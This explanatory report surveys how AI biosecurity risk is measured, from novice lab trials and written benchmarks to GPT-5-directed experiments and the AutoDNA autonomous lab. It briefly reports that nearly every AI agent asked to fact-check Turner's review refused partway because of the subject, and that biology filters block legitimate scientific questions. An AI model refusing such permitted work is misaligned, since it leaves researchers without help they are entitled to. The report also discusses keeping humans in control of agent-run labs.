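Luca Righetti's article for METR draws five lessons from running the Active Site trial. The first is that long trials don't fit release schedules. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, and Righetti counts four leading models released during his trial. He proposes trials about every six months, and more often later, to check how far people can trust the written tests that developers run for each release. He also raises the possibility of a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear.

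Righetti says this approach works only if the developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Both assumptions may be false for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back. Models can also change a lot in six months. By 2026, new models no longer made several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in mid-2025 models.

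His second lesson is to build dedicated teams, because skilled staff, especially good organisers, are scarcer than money. AI companies could fund these teams jointly, or government institutes could run them. He says most of the cost is fixed, so giving recruited participants another model to use is straightforward. But measuring the separate effect of that model, or of live coaching, would require another randomly assigned group, and therefore more participants or smaller groups.

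Third, he wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because the methods will need several attempts to get right.

The fourth lesson is that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate what happens outside them. Righetti says trials are perhaps "first among equals" as a source of evidence. He asks researchers to publish their methods clearly and collect predictions in advance, as Active Site did. Active Site warns in its paper against treating its results as a worst case, or as an estimate of what people could do with better interfaces or automated laboratory tools.

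Righetti thinks developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Filters that block dangerous biological questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for the results would be months late. Developers who use the filters early also learn how often they block legitimate scientific questions, though this hinders the scientists who ask them.

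Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, wrote a review of the field and had AI agents check its facts. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, so Turner finished the checking by hand.

### From test scores to real risk

Turner (2026) announced that review in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. The review examines what biosecurity tests of AI measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. It brings together written tests, trials with people, experiments on safeguards, and developers' safety policies.

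Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines written tests from eight developers and finds that models quickly reach top scores on the publicly described ones. These include tests of practical laboratory skill, which still leave out many of the complications of real work.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) uses a statistical method to estimate how well each benchmark task distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. Many tasks no longer do so. But recent gains have been concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risk, so there is still reason to run the hardest ones. A live-coaching trial would instead test what a person can do with the model.

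In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, another RAND team, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026), examines tests of AI agents, which carry out scientific tasks with many steps instead of answering one question at a time. The team considers these tests promising but warns that how to interpret the results depends on design choices that testers often leave unstated or document poorly. In a test of coaching, one such choice would be whether people type or speak.

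The Frontier Model Forum came close to naming video or voice when it announced the wet-lab study that appears to have become Active Site's trial. *Latest from the FMF* describes a comparison between internet access and "a leading multimodal AI model", meaning one that handles more than text. The term does not necessarily mean video or voice, because it also covers chatbots that accept photos, like those in the trial.

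The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The announcement includes no trial of AI help for novices.

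### When the model directs the work

In some laboratory tests, an AI proposes experiments and people or robots carry them out. *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes one that OpenAI ran with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5's task was to improve a common procedure for joining and copying DNA. In each of five rounds, it proposed eight to ten variations. Scientists tested them against the standard procedure and gave GPT-5 the best results before the next round. They asked clarifying questions but contributed no ideas. In a separate round, GPT-5 proposed 13 versions of a later step.

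The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure from the same amount of starting material. Most of the gain came from a simple change to the later step, which improved the result 36-fold and resembled an idea other researchers had already reported. OpenAI credits a new mechanism that GPT-5 introduced, but by the company's own figures, that mechanism improved the result only 2.6-fold.

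The scientists measured each variation only once in the early rounds, so a weak one could look good by luck. When they retested the top eight, many did less well. They did confirm the final combination in three separate experiments.

The study shows that GPT-5 can learn from laboratory results, but it doesn't measure uplift because no group of scientists tried to improve the same procedure without AI. The 79-fold figure compares the new procedure with the old one. OpenAI ran the study partly to inform its assessment of biological risk, and kept the task narrow and harmless for that reason.

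The project also included a robot, with a language model that turned plain-English instructions into actions and a camera system that located the equipment. One of GPT-5's early procedures beat the standard one 2.13-fold when the robot did the work and 2.39-fold when people did, but the robot's absolute yields were about a tenth of those people achieved. OpenAI lists the finer points of handling cells by hand among the things the robot still needs to learn, which suggests that tacit knowledge matters for machines too.

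OpenAI later worked with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, whose automated laboratory can run experiments for remote customers. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the two companies report that a model directing this laboratory cut the cost of making a protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result. The work took two months and tested more than 36,000 different mixtures, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Few human teams could test that many by hand, so the result is partly due to the laboratory's automation.

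### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives AI agents control of more of the process. *Nature* published the research on 4 November 2026. A user asks for an experiment in ordinary language, and the agents search the literature, choose materials, plan the work, write code for the machines, analyse the results and revise the plan. The developers gave the agents a plain-language description of what each instrument can do and a standard way to operate it (江, 2026, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*). Robotic arms carry samples between more than 20 types of instrument.

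The researchers tested four uses. In the longest, the system took 11,382 machine operations to store digital information in DNA and later recover it exactly. It also made DNA with yields similar to experts', ran several procedures at once 3.2 times as fast, and detected a cancer mutation that clinical testing had also found, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026).

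EconoTimes describes the human role in AutoDNA as maintenance, such as restocking supplies, but Turner (2026) gives a fuller account in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that makes the system look less independent. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared materials, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The tests didn't involve cells or animals. Turner concludes that the research neither shows that novices could do dangerous work with AutoDNA nor measures how much it would help them.

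Claims about autonomous laboratories also need careful checking. In 2023 a paper reported that another such laboratory, the A-Lab, had made dozens of new materials within days. The paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

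Some scientists worry that AutoDNA leaves people too little control. Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who objects that once the operation is running, "you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, who helped develop the system, replies that it would need a dedicated safety and security plan, with human authorisation and a way to pause experiments. AutoDNA already checks its code in a simulation before running it. This check can catch an instruction to measure a sample that isn't in the machine yet, but it can't determine whether the experiment should happen.

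Turner therefore proposes testing what users can do with the complete system, including whether its screening catches prohibited experiments before they run. Such a test would have to let agents act as well as write text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises the related concern that agents may increasingly coordinate several specialised biological tools, from planning to laboratory automation. Testing the model alone could miss what the combination can do. But testing the combination requires access to an expensive laboratory, and the result would apply mainly to places with similar equipment and rules.

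### A different threat model

In the watch dealers' terms, live coaching would help an untrained person make a fake at the kitchen table. AutoDNA is more like a workshop that takes orders, where an AI plans the job and machines do it. The customer needs no manual skill but needs access to the workshop, and its owners can refuse the order. OpenAI's study with Red Queen Bio resembles trained watchmakers following an AI's plan.

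Because of these differences, a test of a coached novice mainly needs to measure whether that person can do the work by hand, while a test of an automated laboratory needs to focus more on the quality of the AI's decisions and the owners' screening. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly argued that an insurmountable skill barrier would shift attention towards insiders and remotely operated laboratories. So neither GPT-5's success in directing scientists nor the robot's low yields is good evidence of how well GPT-5 could coach a beginner.

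Robotic help and live coaching overlap somewhat, because AutoDNA still depended on people to prepare materials and deal with breakdowns. A novice trying to run such a laboratory alone would need to be able to do both, and a live coach might help.

### Speed, safety and publication

Neither Righetti nor Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos think every new model can have its own laboratory trial. Both would combine occasional trials with faster tests, but Righetti would use the trials to check existing written tests, while the Los Alamos team would use them to build new ones. The difference matters for live coaching because, if participants in the trials only type, the results can't show how well a written test predicts what they would do with a live coach.

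The models may change even within one trial. Active Site's participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Adding new models keeps a trial more up to date, but the result then reflects a mixture of models rather than any single one.

Protecting participants can make a test less realistic, because a person working in secret would have no such supervision. Romero-Severson and colleagues want someone to watch participants at all times and recommend a formal ethics review even where the law doesn't require one. They also want clear rules about when observers may step in, since an observer who prevents an accident may also reveal what to do next. Live coaching could make supervision harder, because the observer may have only seconds to stop someone from following bad advice. The models that Sun and colleagues tested underestimated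 laboratory hazards much more often than trained people did.

Researchers might use payment to imitate a wrongdoer's motivation, but Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that the amount must not pressure people into taking part.

Publishing results or test questions can also create risks. When the Frontier Model Forum announced its study, it said that independent experts in biosafety and national security would review all the findings and decide whether and when to release them. Active Site's advisory board considered the ethical risks before authorising publication. The Forum also said that a set of about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats had yet to be reviewed for whether publishing it would spread dangerous information.

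Such reviews are sensible, but they make the public evidence harder to interpret. Righetti wants transparent methods so that policymakers can judge the results, but a board may have good reasons to withhold the details policymakers need. If boards withhold alarming findings more often than reassuring ones, published trials will make AI look less helpful to novices than it is. Active Site's board approved a mostly reassuring result, which doesn't show what it would have done with an alarming one.
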